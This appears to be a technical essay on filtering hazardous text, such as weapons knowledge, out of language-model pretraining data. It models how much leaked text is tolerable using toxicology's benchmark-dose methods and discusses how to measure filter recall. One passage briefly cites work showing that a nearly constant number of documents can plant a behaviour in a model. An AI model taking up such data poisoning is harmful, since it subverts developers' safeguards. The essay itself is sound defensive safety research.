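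Roland and colleagues let half of the target text through. Their models had 400 million parameters, and the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, each about 0.25% of the training data. They hid half of the labels and treated everything unlabelled as harmless, so about 10 million tokens on each subject escaped the filter. They then asked how far through its own training the unfiltered model had reached the same loss on those subjects. The answer was 85%. Removing half of the text had cost the model only the last 15% of its progress, presumably because it learned a good deal from the other half and from ordinary text. (This ratio compares models of one size, so it can't be set directly against the slowdowns of 30 and 7,000.)

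Rathi and Radford also tested their remedy for a poor classifier, which is to lower the threshold so that the filter removes more text. In large enough models, this gave a better combination of high medical loss and low loss on other subjects, although it also made the models somewhat worse at everything. They reason that an aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text but only most of the rest, and that a large model can learn the other subjects from what remains. But a model that learns efficiently from a small amount of biology text may also learn efficiently from a small amount of medical text, so the method works only if the filter leaves far less medical text than biology text.

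### Counting undetected text as equivalent exposure

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoided uncertain labels by using a language as the forget domain. They had a model translate a collection of English children's stories into Spanish, then trained small models on both versions. The English text came to 466 million tokens and the Spanish to 718 million. They knew which text was Spanish, so they could let any share of it past the filter. Spanish loss dropped quickly when even a small share went undetected.

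They also measured a dose-response curve by keeping all the English text, adding increasing amounts of Spanish, and recording the Spanish loss each time. The curve converts any loss into an equivalent exposure, the number of Spanish tokens that would have produced that loss in ordinary training.

Shilov and colleagues used the curve to test an alternative to filtering called gradient masking. The developer reserves a small part of the network for Spanish. Text labelled as Spanish stays in the training data but can change only that part, which the developer deletes after training. Unlabelled Spanish text can change any part of the network, but it mostly changes the reserved part, which already handles Spanish. In one run with a 64-million-parameter model, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, went undetected. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish as badly as an ordinary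 model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens.

The 144 million undetected tokens therefore had the same effect as 965,000, less than 1% as many. This result applies to masking and is no reason to trust a leaky filter, because tokens that an ordinary filter misses have their full effect.

Part of the steepness at low doses probably comes from learning vocabulary. A model that has seen no Spanish gives Spanish words tiny probabilities, and it can learn which ones are common from a small sample. When Shilov and colleagues varied the share that escaped the filter, they corrected for this by adjusting the overall probability of each token after training, and loss still dropped quickly. They did not correct the curve behind the figure of 965,000 in this way, so its early part may reflect little learning of grammar or meaning.

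They also trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, where the labels contain natural mistakes. One filter removed only articles classified as biology, 3.7% of the text. An unfiltered model could match the filtered one on biology with about 5% of the compute, a roughly 20-fold slowdown. A stricter filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science, along with much of the biology scattered through those subjects. This raised the slowdown only to about 25-fold, while the loss of effective compute on the neighbouring subjects rose from 7% to 67%. The biology left in neighbouring articles seems to have taught the model much less than one might expect from the steep curve for Spanish.

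### A small share of a skill

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested the smallest and most precise doses. Most of their models learned chess from records of games. The skill being tested was getting out of check, and a player is in check on about 7% of boards. The models read every move, but of the replies to check, they were trained to predict only a chosen fraction *f*. Marosi and Antal compared models with the same background loss, meaning they were equally good at predicting everything else.

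They found that the odds of choosing a legal escape rose in a straight line with *f*:

$$\text{odds}(f) = f \cdot \text{odds}(1) + (1-f)\cdot \text{odds}(0)$$

Here odds(1) belongs to a model trained on all the replies and odds(0) to a model trained on none. The second is well above zero, because a model learns much of what it needs from ordinary moves. Writing *τ* for this contribution from the rest of the data, the odds as a share of the fully trained model's odds are

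$$\frac{\text{odds}(f)}{\text{odds}(1)} = \frac{f+\tau}{1+\tau}$$

As the models improved, *τ* fell from about 0.15 to 0.014. The table applies the formula to both values. The 0.1% row is an extrapolation, since the smallest non-zero fraction tested was 1%.

| Replies trained on | Weaker model (*τ* = 0.15) | Stronger model (*τ* = 0.014) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 22% | 11% |
| 1% | 14% | 2.4% |
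| 0.1% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 0% | 13% | 1.4% |

In the weaker model, a 1% residual hardly matters, because ordinary chess supplies nearly all of the remaining skill. In the stronger model, the same residual supplies about 40% of the remaining skill. A test on a weak model could therefore suggest that removing the last 1% is pointless, even though it would matter in a stronger one. The formula also has no threshold, since every extra reply raises the odds by the same amount.

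With no adjustable parameters, the formula predicted the results for 15 small chess models to within about 0.04 logits (a logit is a unit on the natural-log scale of odds). It also worked fairly well for a factual skill, naming countries' capitals, in 7-billion-parameter models trained on 30% of the relevant tokens. But unless Marosi and Antal fitted *τ* to the data, it missed by 0.26 to 1.7 logits on six other skills, drawn from the board game Othello, chemical notation and bracket patterns. So the straight line is well supported for chess but much less so for other skills.

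Chess rules are also unusually easy to infer from ordinary moves, and the replies the models didn't train on were still in their input. Deleting whole games that contained a check delayed the skill 78% to 87% as much as the formula's kind of thinning did at the same residual.

### Why filters improve with scale while residuals get more dangerous

Filtering becomes more effective as models grow, even though larger models need fewer exposures to learn a fact. Filtering's effectiveness is measured by comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, while the number of exposures needed reflects how much a model learns from a given amount of text.

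A filtered model can learn more as it grows and still fall further behind. Suppose that with compute *C*, the loss on medical text is $k_b C^{-\alpha}$ for unfiltered models and $k_f C^{-\beta}$ for filtered ones. Rathi and Radford found a smaller exponent for the filtered models, so *β* < *α*. Setting the two losses equal gives the slowdown:

$$S(C) = \left(\frac{k_f}{k_b}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

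The slowdown grows with compute even though the filtered model's loss keeps falling. With invented values of 0.05 for *α* and 0.03 for *β*, a hundredfold increase in compute would make the slowdown about six times as large, while the filtered model's medical loss fell by 13%. Judged by the slowdown, the filter would look about six times as effective, even though the model had become better at medicine.

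The chess models show the same pattern. As background loss fell from 2.6 to 1.8 nats, models trained on none of the replies to check fell a further 1.39 logits behind fully trained ones. But small models trained on 10% of the replies still reached a 70% probability of a legal escape, though only once their background loss was 0.40 nats lower than a fully trained model had needed. The delay was about the same in models with up to 3 billion parameters. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays a capability, and that stronger models later need less data to catch up.

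A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. For a filtered model, it has to establish what that model can do, so it requires the absolute measure. A large slowdown is a good reason to think the filter is worth using, but the help a would-be attacker gets from the filtered model doesn't depend on how much better the unfiltered model is.

Rathi and Radford warn that even the relative trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through the filter, or from examples that a user or a search tool supplies. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to need increasingly accurate classifiers, citing the finding by Souly and colleagues that a nearly constant number of documents can plant a behaviour.

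The existing scaling results can't rule this out. When Roland and colleagues varied model size, they gave the filter complete labels, and they hid half of the labels only at 400 million parameters. The largest model in the label-flipping runs had 521 million parameters. Casper and colleagues still list as open problems how much data a dangerous capability needs and how this amount changes with scale.

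### From Spanish and medicine to weapons text

Apart from the chess and capitals experiments, these studies vary the residual and measure only the loss. Rathi and Radford gave exams only to their largest models, because the smaller ones did too badly even without filtering, so nobody knows how exam scores change as labelling errors increase. Loss can improve well before a model has any usable knowledge, so the steep early part of the loss curves probably makes a small residual look more dangerous than it is.

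The doses were also far larger than a good filter would leave. If 1% of the Spanish text escapes, the model trains on 7.2 million tokens of it, or 1.5% of the corpus. Even the equivalent exposure of 965,000 tokens would be about 0.2%. The hypothetical filter with 99% recall leaves hazardous text at two tokens per million, a thousand times less than that 0.2%. Even if a curve measured at these higher shares is steep near its left-hand end, it gives no information about the range that matters for weapons text.

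The content of the residual may matter as much as its size. In the image models that Friedrich and colleagues trained, the unsafe images in the original corpus raised the rate of unsafe outputs by 4.1 percentage points. Pictures of weapons or drugs made up 37.5% of those images but accounted for only 0.8 points of the increase. Medicine and Spanish are also broad subjects in which thousands of passages teach much the same thing, whereas a weapons procedure may depend on a few facts that appear in very few documents.

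## The benchmark-dose method and a worked example

Toxicologists routinely set limits at doses far below any they can test. They give each group of animals a different dose of a chemical, usually much higher than people would encounter, and leave a control group unexposed. They then count how many animals in each group develop a tumour or some other harm, and compare the groups to decide what dose is tolerable. Their methods have changed since the 1980s, for reasons that apply just as well to language models.

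### The highest dose with no visible effect

The traditional answer is the no-observed-adverse-effect level, the highest tested dose at which the researchers detected no harm. A weak experiment detects less harm, so a company that tests fewer animals tends to get a higher "safe" dose. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012), if none of the 10 animals in a group is affected, the true rate could still be as high as 31%. The limit is 17% with 20 animals and 7% with 50.

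The hidden effects are often large. EPA cites simulations and reanalyses in which doses that qualified as no-effect levels raised the response by 5% to 20% on average. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Food Safety Authority, puts the average at close to 10% for effects that an animal either has or doesn't have. The no-effect level must also be one of the doses the researchers tested, and it doesn't reflect how steeply the response rises at higher doses. If every tested dose caused harm, the experiment doesn't provide a no-effect level.

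A developer could make the same mistake with a filter. Suppose the developer tests a filtered model and a model trained on no hazardous text on 100 four-option questions, and both score near 25%. The standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so a 10-point rise caused by leftover hazardous text would often go unnoticed. With 10,000 questions, the standard error would be about 0.6 points and the same rise would be obvious. A developer who used the shorter test would therefore declare a larger amount of leftover hazardous text safe.

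### A small effect chosen in advance

In 1984 the statistician Kenny Crump proposed instead estimating the dose that causes a particular small increase in harm. The analyst fits a curve to the results from all the doses, then reads off the dose at which the curve reaches that increase.

The usual measure of the increase is extra risk. If *P*(*d*) is the probability of harm at dose *d*, then

$$\text{extra risk} = \frac{P(d) - P(0)}{1 - P(0)}$$

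The denominator is the share of animals that would have stayed healthy without the chemical, so extra risk is the fraction of those animals that the chemical harms. The benchmark response (BMR) is the extra risk that the analyst chooses as the level of concern. The benchmark dose (BMD) is the dose at which the fitted curve reaches the BMR.

*Bayesian Model-Averaged Benchmark Dose Analysis Via Reparameterized Quantal-Response Models* (Fang, Piegorsch and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from a US government study of cumene, an industrial solvent. Lung tumours developed in 4 of 50 unexposed female mice. In groups of 50 that breathed cumene for two years, tumours developed in 31 mice at 125 parts per million, 42 at 250 and 46 at 500. The background rate is 8%, so the extra risk at the lowest exposure is (0.62 − 0.08) / 0.92, or 59%. The study did not identify a no-effect level, but it can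 still yield a benchmark dose.

The BMDL is the lower confidence limit of the benchmark dose, usually set so that the true benchmark dose has a 5% chance of being lower. Regulators use it as the starting point for setting an exposure limit. A study with few animals gives a wide range of plausible benchmark doses and therefore a low BMDL, so a weak experiment now leads to a stricter exposure limit instead of a laxer one.

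Analysts choose the BMR by judging how large an effect matters, within the limits of what an experiment can detect. Fang and colleagues report that most analysts choose between 1% and 10%. EPA asks analysts to always report the dose for 10%, because that is near the smallest effect most cancer studies can detect, but it doesn't treat 10% as an acceptable risk. Some responses, such as body weight, vary continuously and don't divide animals into harmed and unharmed. For those, EPA prefers the smallest change that experts consider biologically important or, failing that, a change equal to one standard deviation of the control group.

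EPA's website still listed the 2012 manual in August 2025. The European manual replaced versions from 2009 and 2017. Its main change is that it now recommends Bayesian methods, which express uncertainty about the benchmark dose as a probability distribution.

### Four common curves

The table gives the extra risk *E*(*d*) for four curves that analysts often fit, and the benchmark dose at which each curve's extra risk equals the chosen BMR, *B*.

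| Curve | Extra risk at dose *d* | Benchmark dose |
|---|---|---|
| One-hit | $1 - e^{-bd}$ | $-\ln(1-B)/b$ |
| Weibull | $1 - e^{-bd^{k}}$ | $\left(-\ln(1-B)/b\right)^{1/k}$ |
| Log-logistic | $\dfrac{d^{n}}{K^{n}+d^{n}}$ | $K\left(\dfrac{B}{1-B}\right)^{1/n}$ |
| Hill | $\dfrac{M d^{n}}{K^{n}+d^{n}}$ | $K\left(\dfrac{B}{M-B}\right)^{1/n}$ |

The one-hit curve describes harm that a single event can cause, such as one molecule damaging one gene, where each unit of dose adds the same chance of a hit. The curve is almost straight at low doses. The Weibull curve adds an exponent *k* to the dose. If *k* is 2, halving a low dose cuts the extra risk to a quarter.

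The log-logistic curve is S-shaped when *n* is above 1. It reaches half its maximum at dose *K*, and *n* sets how steeply it rises. These three curves all approach an extra risk of 100% at high doses. The Hill curve levels off at *M* instead, which suits a response that stops rising well before everyone is affected.

The choice of curve can matter even when the data look clear. A one-hit curve drawn through the two lowest exposures in the cumene study puts the dose for 10% extra risk at 15 parts per million. A log-logistic curve drawn through the three lowest puts it at 29. Both curves match the tumour rate of about 84% that the researchers observed at 250 parts per million, but nobody tested a dose near 15 or 29.

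Analysts often require *k* to be at least 1, because a smaller value makes the Weibull curve infinitely steep at zero dose. EPA warns that such fits can be "improbably steep" at low doses. Requiring *k* to be at least 1 would be harder to justify for training text. For example, when Shilov and colleagues let known shares of Spanish text past a filter, the first small share lowered the loss the most.

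### Averaging over curves

Since no one knows the right curve, More and colleagues recommend averaging over many of them. For a continuous response, their method uses eight curves, each with two assumptions about how individual results scatter, for a total of 16 models. In the average, model number *k* gets the weight

$$w_k = \frac{p_k L_k}{p_1 L_1 + p_2 L_2 + \ldots + p_{16} L_{16}}$$

*p*ₖ is the weight the analyst gives model *k* before seeing the data, usually the same for every model. *L*ₖ is the probability of the data under that model, averaged over the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand.

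Suppose a one-hit curve gets a weight of 70% and a log-logistic curve gets 30%. The analyst draws 7,000 plausible benchmark doses from the first fit and 3,000 from the second, then sorts all 10,000. The 500th smallest is the BMDL. It reflects uncertainty about which curve is right as well as noise in the data, so it reduces the harm from choosing a single wrong curve.

But the average depends on which curves are included. Das (2016), in *Benchmark Dose Estimation using a Family of Link Functions*, points out that averaging solves only part of the problem, because the true curve may be unlike any on a finite list. The weights are also hard to calculate exactly. Minewaki, Ohigashi and Sozu (2024), in *Evaluating marginal likelihood approximations of dose-response relationship models in Bayesian benchmark dose*, compared five ways to approximate them, including those built into standard software,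 on four real datasets. The approximations gave different weights and benchmark doses, and some were badly wrong on some of the datasets.

The interval around the benchmark dose can also be unreliable when a study is small. *A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (2026) describes a small study in which intervals computed by repeatedly resampling the data depended heavily on the number of resamples. A Bayesian analysis gave stable results, but if its assumptions are wrong, even a stable interval can miss the true benchmark dose.

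### Thresholds and straight lines

For most of the twentieth century, toxicologists generally assumed that a chemical causes harm only above a minimum dose, since the body can break down small amounts or repair their effects. They made an exception for cancer, assuming that its risk rises in a straight line from zero dose, partly because one mutation could in theory start a tumour. According to the EPA, regulators are replacing this division with case-by-case judgements about how each chemical causes harm.

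There is another argument for a straight line, and it applies even to curves with a very flat start. Some people get cancer without exposure to the chemical, so perhaps the processes that cause those cases already act like a background dose *b*. If the chemical adds to the same processes, the risk at dose *d* is *F*(*b* + *d*) for some curve *F*, and for small doses

$$F(b+d) - F(b) \approx F'(b)\,d$$

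The added risk is proportional to the dose as long as *F* is already rising at *b*. A flat stretch of *F* near zero doesn't change this, because everyone's dose is already above zero.

Ordinary biology text could be the background dose for a language model. If textbooks give a model part of what it needs for a hazardous task, even the first few leftover documents could add to its ability. Marosi and Antal's chess models, which learned part of the skill from ordinary moves, followed this pattern. The argument fails if the ordinary text supplies too little to reach the rising part of the dose-response curve, or if the hazardous text contains facts the model can't infer from other text, as the invented biographies did in the experiments by Gu and colleagues.

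Experiments at moderate doses can't settle the dispute, because a straight line and a threshold curve can fit the results equally well. Experiments at low doses would need too many animals. Suppose a chemical causes 10% extra risk at 100 units, with a background risk of 8%. At 1 unit, the straight line predicts 0.1% extra risk and the threshold curve predicts none. To measure that difference with a standard error half its size, researchers would need about 700,000 animals in each group.

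Regulators draw a straight line from the BMDL down to the background if they assume the response is linear, and divide the BMDL by safety factors if they assume a threshold. The straight line underestimates the risk at the lowest doses if the response rises fastest there, as loss on Spanish did. Toxicologists usually consider the line cautious because most of the alternatives they consider start flat and curve upwards.

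### Applying the method to training data

More and colleagues think their method could work outside toxicology if the response never reverses direction as the dose rises and the analyst defines the effect relative to the background. Both conditions need checking for language models. In one test by Wei and colleagues, accuracy on reworded puzzles fell as the number of planted copies rose, and a benchmark dose for that response would be meaningless.

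The parts of a toxicology study correspond to a training experiment as follows.

| Toxicology | Training |
|---|---|
| Dose of a chemical | Exposures, tokens or share of hazardous text |
| Control group | Models trained on no hazardous text |
| Background rate of harm | Score at zero dose, including lucky guesses |
| One animal, or one litter | One training run with its own random seed |
| Several measurements on one animal | Many questions put to one model |

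The simplest background is the score expected from guessing, which is 25% on four-option questions. A score of *S* then corresponds to an extra risk of (*S* − 0.25) / 0.75, the usual correction for guessing. For example, a score of 32.5% is an extra risk of 10%.

But a model trained without hazardous text may beat 25% by using ordinary biology knowledge or test-taking tricks. If it scores 31%, a developer who used 25% as the background would calculate 8% extra risk for a model that had no hazardous exposure. So the developer should measure the background on the zero-dose models.

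The last two rows of the table matter most for the statistics. Two models trained on the same data differ because a random seed sets their initial parameters and often the order of the text. Toxicologists know this problem from studies of birth defects. Fetuses in one litter share a mother, so ten affected fetuses from one litter are much weaker evidence than ten from different litters, and EPA considers it more rigorous to analyse the proportion affected in each litter. A model's answers likewise share one set of parameters. With *r* runs and *m* questions per run, the variance of the average score is roughly

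$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{r} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{question}}^2}{r\,m}$$

where *σ*²_run is the variance between runs and *σ*²_question is the variance between answers within a run. Asking more questions shrinks only the second term. A million questions put to one model would measure that model very precisely and say nothing about how much the next seed would differ.

If the response is loss, calculating EPA's fallback BMR of one control standard deviation also requires more than one zero-dose run, because the BMR would be the standard deviation of the loss across those runs.

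The choice of doses also affects precision. EPA describes a simulation in which the most precise designs had two doses above background, one of them near the BMR. Doubling the litters at each dose from 10 to 20 then made almost no difference. A developer with enough compute for a dozen runs would probably do better to spread them over several low doses, repeating some, than to train a dozen models on the full corpus and its filtered version. O'Brien and colleagues' published scores for weapons knowledge come from only three levels of filtering, and two of those left residuals of unknown size.

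### A worked example with unsafe images

Friedrich and colleagues trained image models on known shares of unsafe images and tested more doses than most studies do. Their data can illustrate the calculation, but the result is not a proposed limit for image models, let alone for weapons text. The calculation treats the share of unsafe images as the dose because every model trained for the same number of updates.

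They judged 10,000 images from each model. The table shows the full-size corpora.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs | Rate | Extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,656 | 16.56% | 0 |
| 1.21% | 2,062 | 20.62% | 4.87% |
| 5% | 2,546 | 25.46% | 10.67% |
| 9.6% | 2,636 | 26.36% | 11.75% |

The extra risk at 1.21%, for example, is (0.2062 − 0.1656) / (1 − 0.1656) = 0.0487.

The response levels off far below 100%, so the Hill curve is the natural choice. The one-hit curve would be a poor one: drawn through the first two doses, it predicts a rate of 32% at the third. Turning the Hill formula upside down makes it easy to solve by hand:

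$$\frac{1}{E} = \frac{1}{M} + \frac{K^{n}}{M}\cdot\frac{1}{d^{n}}$$

For a fixed exponent *n*, this is a straight line in 1/*d*ⁿ, and the measurements at 1.21% and 5% determine it. With *n* = 1 and the dose in percent, the slope is

$$\frac{1/0.0487 - 1/0.1067}{1/1.21 - 1/5} = \frac{20.55 - 9.38}{0.826 - 0.200} = 17.84$$

and the intercept is 9.38 − 17.84 × 0.2 = 5.81. For a BMR of 5%, 1/*E* is 20, so the benchmark dose is 17.84 / (20 − 5.81) = 1.26%. For a BMR of 1%, 1/*E* is 100, and the benchmark dose is 17.84 / (100 − 5.81) = 0.19%.

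With *n* = 2, the same steps use 1/*d*² in place of 1/*d*. The slope becomes 17.38 and the intercept 8.68, so the benchmark doses are √(17.38 / 11.32) = 1.24% and √(17.38 / 91.32) = 0.44%.

The next table adds three other curves. The first is a Hill curve whose exponent, 1.57, makes it pass through all four doses, and the second is the one-hit curve through the first two. The third, with an exponent of 1.16, is the Hill curve that Friedrich and colleagues fitted to all seven of their main models, including those trained on smaller corpora. The final two columns compare the predictions with results at 9.6% and at 0.6%, a dose that none of the curves was fitted to.

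| Curve | Dose at 5% extra risk | Dose at 1% extra risk | Rate at 9.6% | Rise at 0.6%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill, exponent 1 | 1.26% | 0.19% | 27.4% | 2.4 |
| Hill, exponent 2 | 1.24% | 0.44% | 26.0% | 1.5 |
| Hill, exponent 1.57 | 1.25% | 0.34% | 26.4% (fitted) | 1.8 |
| One-hit | 1.24% | 0.24% | 43.8% | 2.1 |
| Friedrich and colleagues' fit | 0.83% | 0.14% | 26.3% | 3.3 |
| Measured | | | 26.4% | 2.7 |

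The first four curves agree on the dose for 5% extra risk because one of the measured doses, 1.21%, causes almost exactly that much. Friedrich and colleagues' curve gives a lower dose because the smaller corpora produced more unsafe images at the same share. It predicts a rate of 21.9% at a dose of 1.21%, but the full-size corpus gave 20.6%.

At 1% extra risk, no nearby measurement constrains the curves, and the highest estimate is three times the lowest. The curves differ even more at lower shares. A filter that caught 99% of the original unsafe images would leave a share of about 0.012%, where the curve with exponent 1 gives about 80 times as much extra risk as the curve with exponent 2. Even with exponent 1, the risk rises by only 0.06 percentage points, and measuring that would take more than three million images from each model.

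The two checks favour different exponents, so they don't settle which is better. At 9.6%, the curve with exponent 2 misses by 0.4 points and the one with exponent 1 misses by 1.1. At 0.6%, the curve with exponent 1 is closer, but Friedrich and colleagues tested that model on only 4,000 prompts. The zero-dose model's rate on those prompts was 15.6%, so the comparison has to use the rise over that figure. The standard error of the rise is about 0.8 points, so the result is consistent with either curve. Model averaging wouldn't settle the question either, because both curves pass exactly through the data at the first three doses, and those data would do little to favour either curve.

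A threshold above 0.6% is harder to reconcile with the 0.6% model, whose rise of 2.7 points is more than three standard errors from zero. But that standard error includes only the noise from the choice of prompts, and the researchers trained just one model at this dose.

The higher doses also contain a different mixture from the lower ones. To reach 5% and 9.6% in the full-size corpus, Friedrich and colleagues added equal numbers of duplicates from each of nine categories of unsafe image. This made rare categories much more common, such as self-harm, which made up 0.2% of the original unsafe images. A toxicologist would hesitate to put two different mixtures of chemicals on one curve. The change probably matters little here, because a smaller corpus that reached 9.6% without duplicates produced nearly the same rate, 26.2%.

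### Why a cautious limit needs more runs

None of the figures in the table is a BMDL. Calculating one requires an estimate of how much the rates would change if the researchers repeated the whole experiment with new seeds, and two checks by Friedrich and colleagues produced very different estimates.

When they retrained the models at 0%, 1.21% and 9.6% with a second seed, the final rates differed by at most 0.4 points. A 5% extra risk is a rise of 4.2 points, about ten times that difference, while a 1% extra risk is a rise of 0.8 points, only twice as large. If the zero-dose rate were 0.4 points higher or lower, the dose for 5% extra risk would range from 1.1% to 1.4%. The choice of exponent would still matter more at 1% extra risk.

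In the other check, they trained five models at 0% and five at 1.21%, then generated images from each model with five further seeds. The average rate ranged from 21.6% to 22.0% across the models at 1.21%, but from 14.5% to 19.3% across those at 0%. The published table seems to contain an error, because the row for the first training seed and the column for the first generation seed hold identical numbers in both groups. Without that row and column, the averages at 0% still range from 15.3% to 19.3%.

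Friedrich and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 16.7% to 18.8% for the zero-dose rate. They treat the 25 measurements as independent, but the measurements come from only five training runs. This is like treating fetuses from the same litter as independent. Using the training runs as the units gives an interval of 15.3% to 20.1%, more than twice as wide. That interval is still below the rates at the 1.21% dose, so the finding that unsafe images raise the rate still holds.

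The benchmark dose is more fragile. The standard deviation between the five zero-dose runs is about 2 points. Moving the background up or down by that much, with the other rates unchanged, gives these ranges:

| Curve | Dose at 5% extra risk | Dose at 1% extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hill, exponent 1 | 0.7% to 2.6% | 0.11% to 0.46% |
| Hill, exponent 2 | 0.9% to 2.1% | 0.32% to 0.69% |

These ranges leave out the noise at the other doses, which have too few repeat runs to estimate it, so they are not confidence intervals. The 5% dose, for example, has only one run. A Hill curve with a free exponent also has four adjustable parameters, including the background, so it can pass exactly through the four full-size doses, leaving no residuals from which to estimate the error.

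The number of runs required depends on which check is right. Measuring a rise of 0.8 points with a standard error half that size would take about two runs at each dose if the standard deviation between runs were 0.4 points, but nearly 50 if it were 2 points. Friedrich and colleagues' original runs averaged about 120 GPU-hours each, so comparing two doses could take more than 11,000 GPU-hours, over three times the compute budget of their experiments. A large language model would take far more compute per run, which is a good reason to develop the method on small models and harmless subjects.

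### What exists for language models

The groups that filtered weapons text, O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, did not calculate a benchmark dose for hazardous knowledge, and their few doses could not have supported one. The formula that Christoph and colleagues fitted to ordinary facts in Wikipedia comes closer. Its background is 12%, and the extra risk after *x* counted sentences simplifies to

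$$E(x) = 1 - (1+x)^{-\alpha}$$

For the best of their eight models (*α* = 0.12), a single sentence gives an extra risk of 8%, and the benchmark dose for a 10% extra risk is 1.4 sentences. For the worst (*α* = 0.084), the benchmark dose is 2.5 sentences.

The formula has the usual weaknesses of counts from natural text, and the models only had to pick the right answer from a list. The benchmark dose for answering without a list, or for carrying out a procedure that needs ten such facts, could be many times larger. A filter may therefore have more room for error on those tasks than the formula implies, since taken literally it would leave almost none.

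## From a tolerable dose to a required filter, and how uncertain the answer is

Suppose that experiments had established a tolerable dose of *D* exposures to some item, such as a fact or one step of a procedure. A cautious developer would use a BMDL, the lower confidence limit of the benchmark dose. If the item occurs *k* times in the training data and the filter has recall *r*, about *k*(1 − *r*) exposures survive. Keeping that number at or below *D* requires

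$$r \ge 1 - \frac{D}{k}$$

The table shows the result for a *D* of 100, an invented figure.

| Times the item occurs | Recall the developer needs |
|---|---|
| 100 or fewer | None |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% |

The same filter has to catch every hazardous item, so the most common items determine the recall it needs. The keyword filter that O'Brien and colleagues built, with a measured recall of 98%, would be good enough for items that occur up to 5,000 times. Training on the corpus twice doubles *k*, and removing duplicates lowers it. A model with ten times the parameters may need only a quarter to a nineteenth as many exposures. *D* would then fall to between 25 and 5, and the required recall in the last row of the table would rise to between 99.975% and 99.995%.

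The formula also gives only the average number of exposures that survive filtering. If *D* is 100 and the filter misses documents at random, a developer who aims for an average of 100 will exceed the limit about half the time. For a 95% chance of staying within it, the developer should aim for 85, which hardly changes the requirement. But if *D* is 3, the developer should aim for about 1.4, so the filter can miss less than half as much as the formula allows.

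A developer who only wants to block one indispensable step of a procedure may be able to use a weaker filter. If that step depends on a hard-to-find fact that occurs 1,000 times, a recall of 90% might be enough, even if other steps depend on facts that occur 100,000 times. Facts that common are probably in textbooks, so filtering them out does little to hinder an attacker. But the developer may be wrong about which step is indispensable.

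### Why misses cluster

The formula assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch every occurrence of an item, but real filters miss some kinds of text far more often than others.

Language is the most obvious reason. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that only about 40% of documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, passed an earlier dataset's test for English. A developer who trains a multilingual model on the rest needs a filter that works in many languages, and training examples for one are scarce. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a set of open models, describes a toxicity filter that used a separate classifier for each of nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each. When a filter removes a fixed share of documents, its recall depends on how common toxic text is. If 8% of the documents in a language were toxic, even a perfect classifier would leave three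 eighths of the toxic documents in the data.

A filter's accuracy also depends on the format and wording of the text. In the model card for its Privacy Filter, which finds personal information in text, OpenAI (2026) reports that accuracy still drops in some cases because of script, formatting or language conventions. O'Brien and colleagues kept only keywords that had at least 40% of their occurrences in papers on the target subjects. This reduces false alarms, but the filter may miss a page that explains the same idea in everyday words, because the page contains too few of the keywords.

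Hazardous passages can also sit inside harmless documents. Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reproduces a web page about growing vegetables in water that contains a single sentence on *E. coli* and salmonella. A document filter has to delete the whole page or keep the sentence. Rathi and Radford also point out that their classifier detects text about a subject, which isn't quite the same as text that improves a model's ability in it. Some passages that improve that ability may look irrelevant and get through.

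A developer can allow for these differences by adding up the occurrences that remain after filtering in each kind of text. The table shows this sum for a hypothetical item that occurs 10,000 times.

| Where the item occurs | Occurrences | Recall | Exposures left |
|---|---|---|---|
| English documents on the subject | 9,000 | 99.9% | 9 |
| Passages in documents on other subjects | 700 | 60% | 280 |
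| Documents in other languages | 300 | 20% | 240 |
| All text | 10,000 | 94.7% | 529 |

With a *D* of 100, this filter fails, and perfecting it on English documents would remove only nine more exposures. A developer who tested it only on such documents would report a recall of 99.9%. (The 240 exposures in other languages would mainly affect answers in those languages.)

Researchers know little about how much clustered misses matter in practice. The experiments with known leaks mostly let text through at random, and Glarou and Jaggi say they did not test the effect of missing whole subdomains.

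### Measuring recall

To measure recall, a developer collects documents that experts have labelled hazardous, runs the filter on them and counts the misses. A perfect score on a small sample proves little. If the filter's true miss rate is *m*, it catches all *n* documents with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a perfect score is

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

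Showing a recall of 99.9% with 95% confidence therefore takes about 3,000 labelled documents and no misses. With one miss, it takes about 4,700.

The documents also need to be independent of each other. O'Brien and colleagues tested their keyword list on 9,782 hazardous documents, and it missed about 190. But only 2,444 of the 9,782 were original papers. The rest were those papers rewritten by a language model as lectures, exams and articles. A filter that catches a paper will probably catch its rewrites too, so the test is less informative than its size suggests. Even catching all of 2,444 independent papers would fall slightly short of proving that a filter catches 99.9% of hazardous documents.

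A larger problem is that the labelled hazardous documents are not a random sample. In the imaginary corpus of 500 million documents, one in 5,000 is hazardous, so finding 3,000 hazardous ones by random sampling would mean reading 15 million. Developers instead start from a collection of known hazardous papers, or label only documents that a filter has already flagged. Both methods miss hazardous documents that nobody recognises and no filter flags, so the measured recall is too high.

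Sampling from the text that the filter kept avoids this. If reviewers read *n* random documents from that text and find nothing hazardous, they can be 95% confident that the hazardous share is below 3/*n*. To show that fewer than 1,000 hazardous documents remain among 499 million, they would need to read about 1.5 million. A language model could do most of the reading, but its mistakes would then limit the accuracy of the result. Comparing two filters takes less work. If one catches 90% of what the other catches, its recall might be about 90%. This holds only if the two filters miss different documents, and filters that both rely on English vocabulary will miss many of the same ones.

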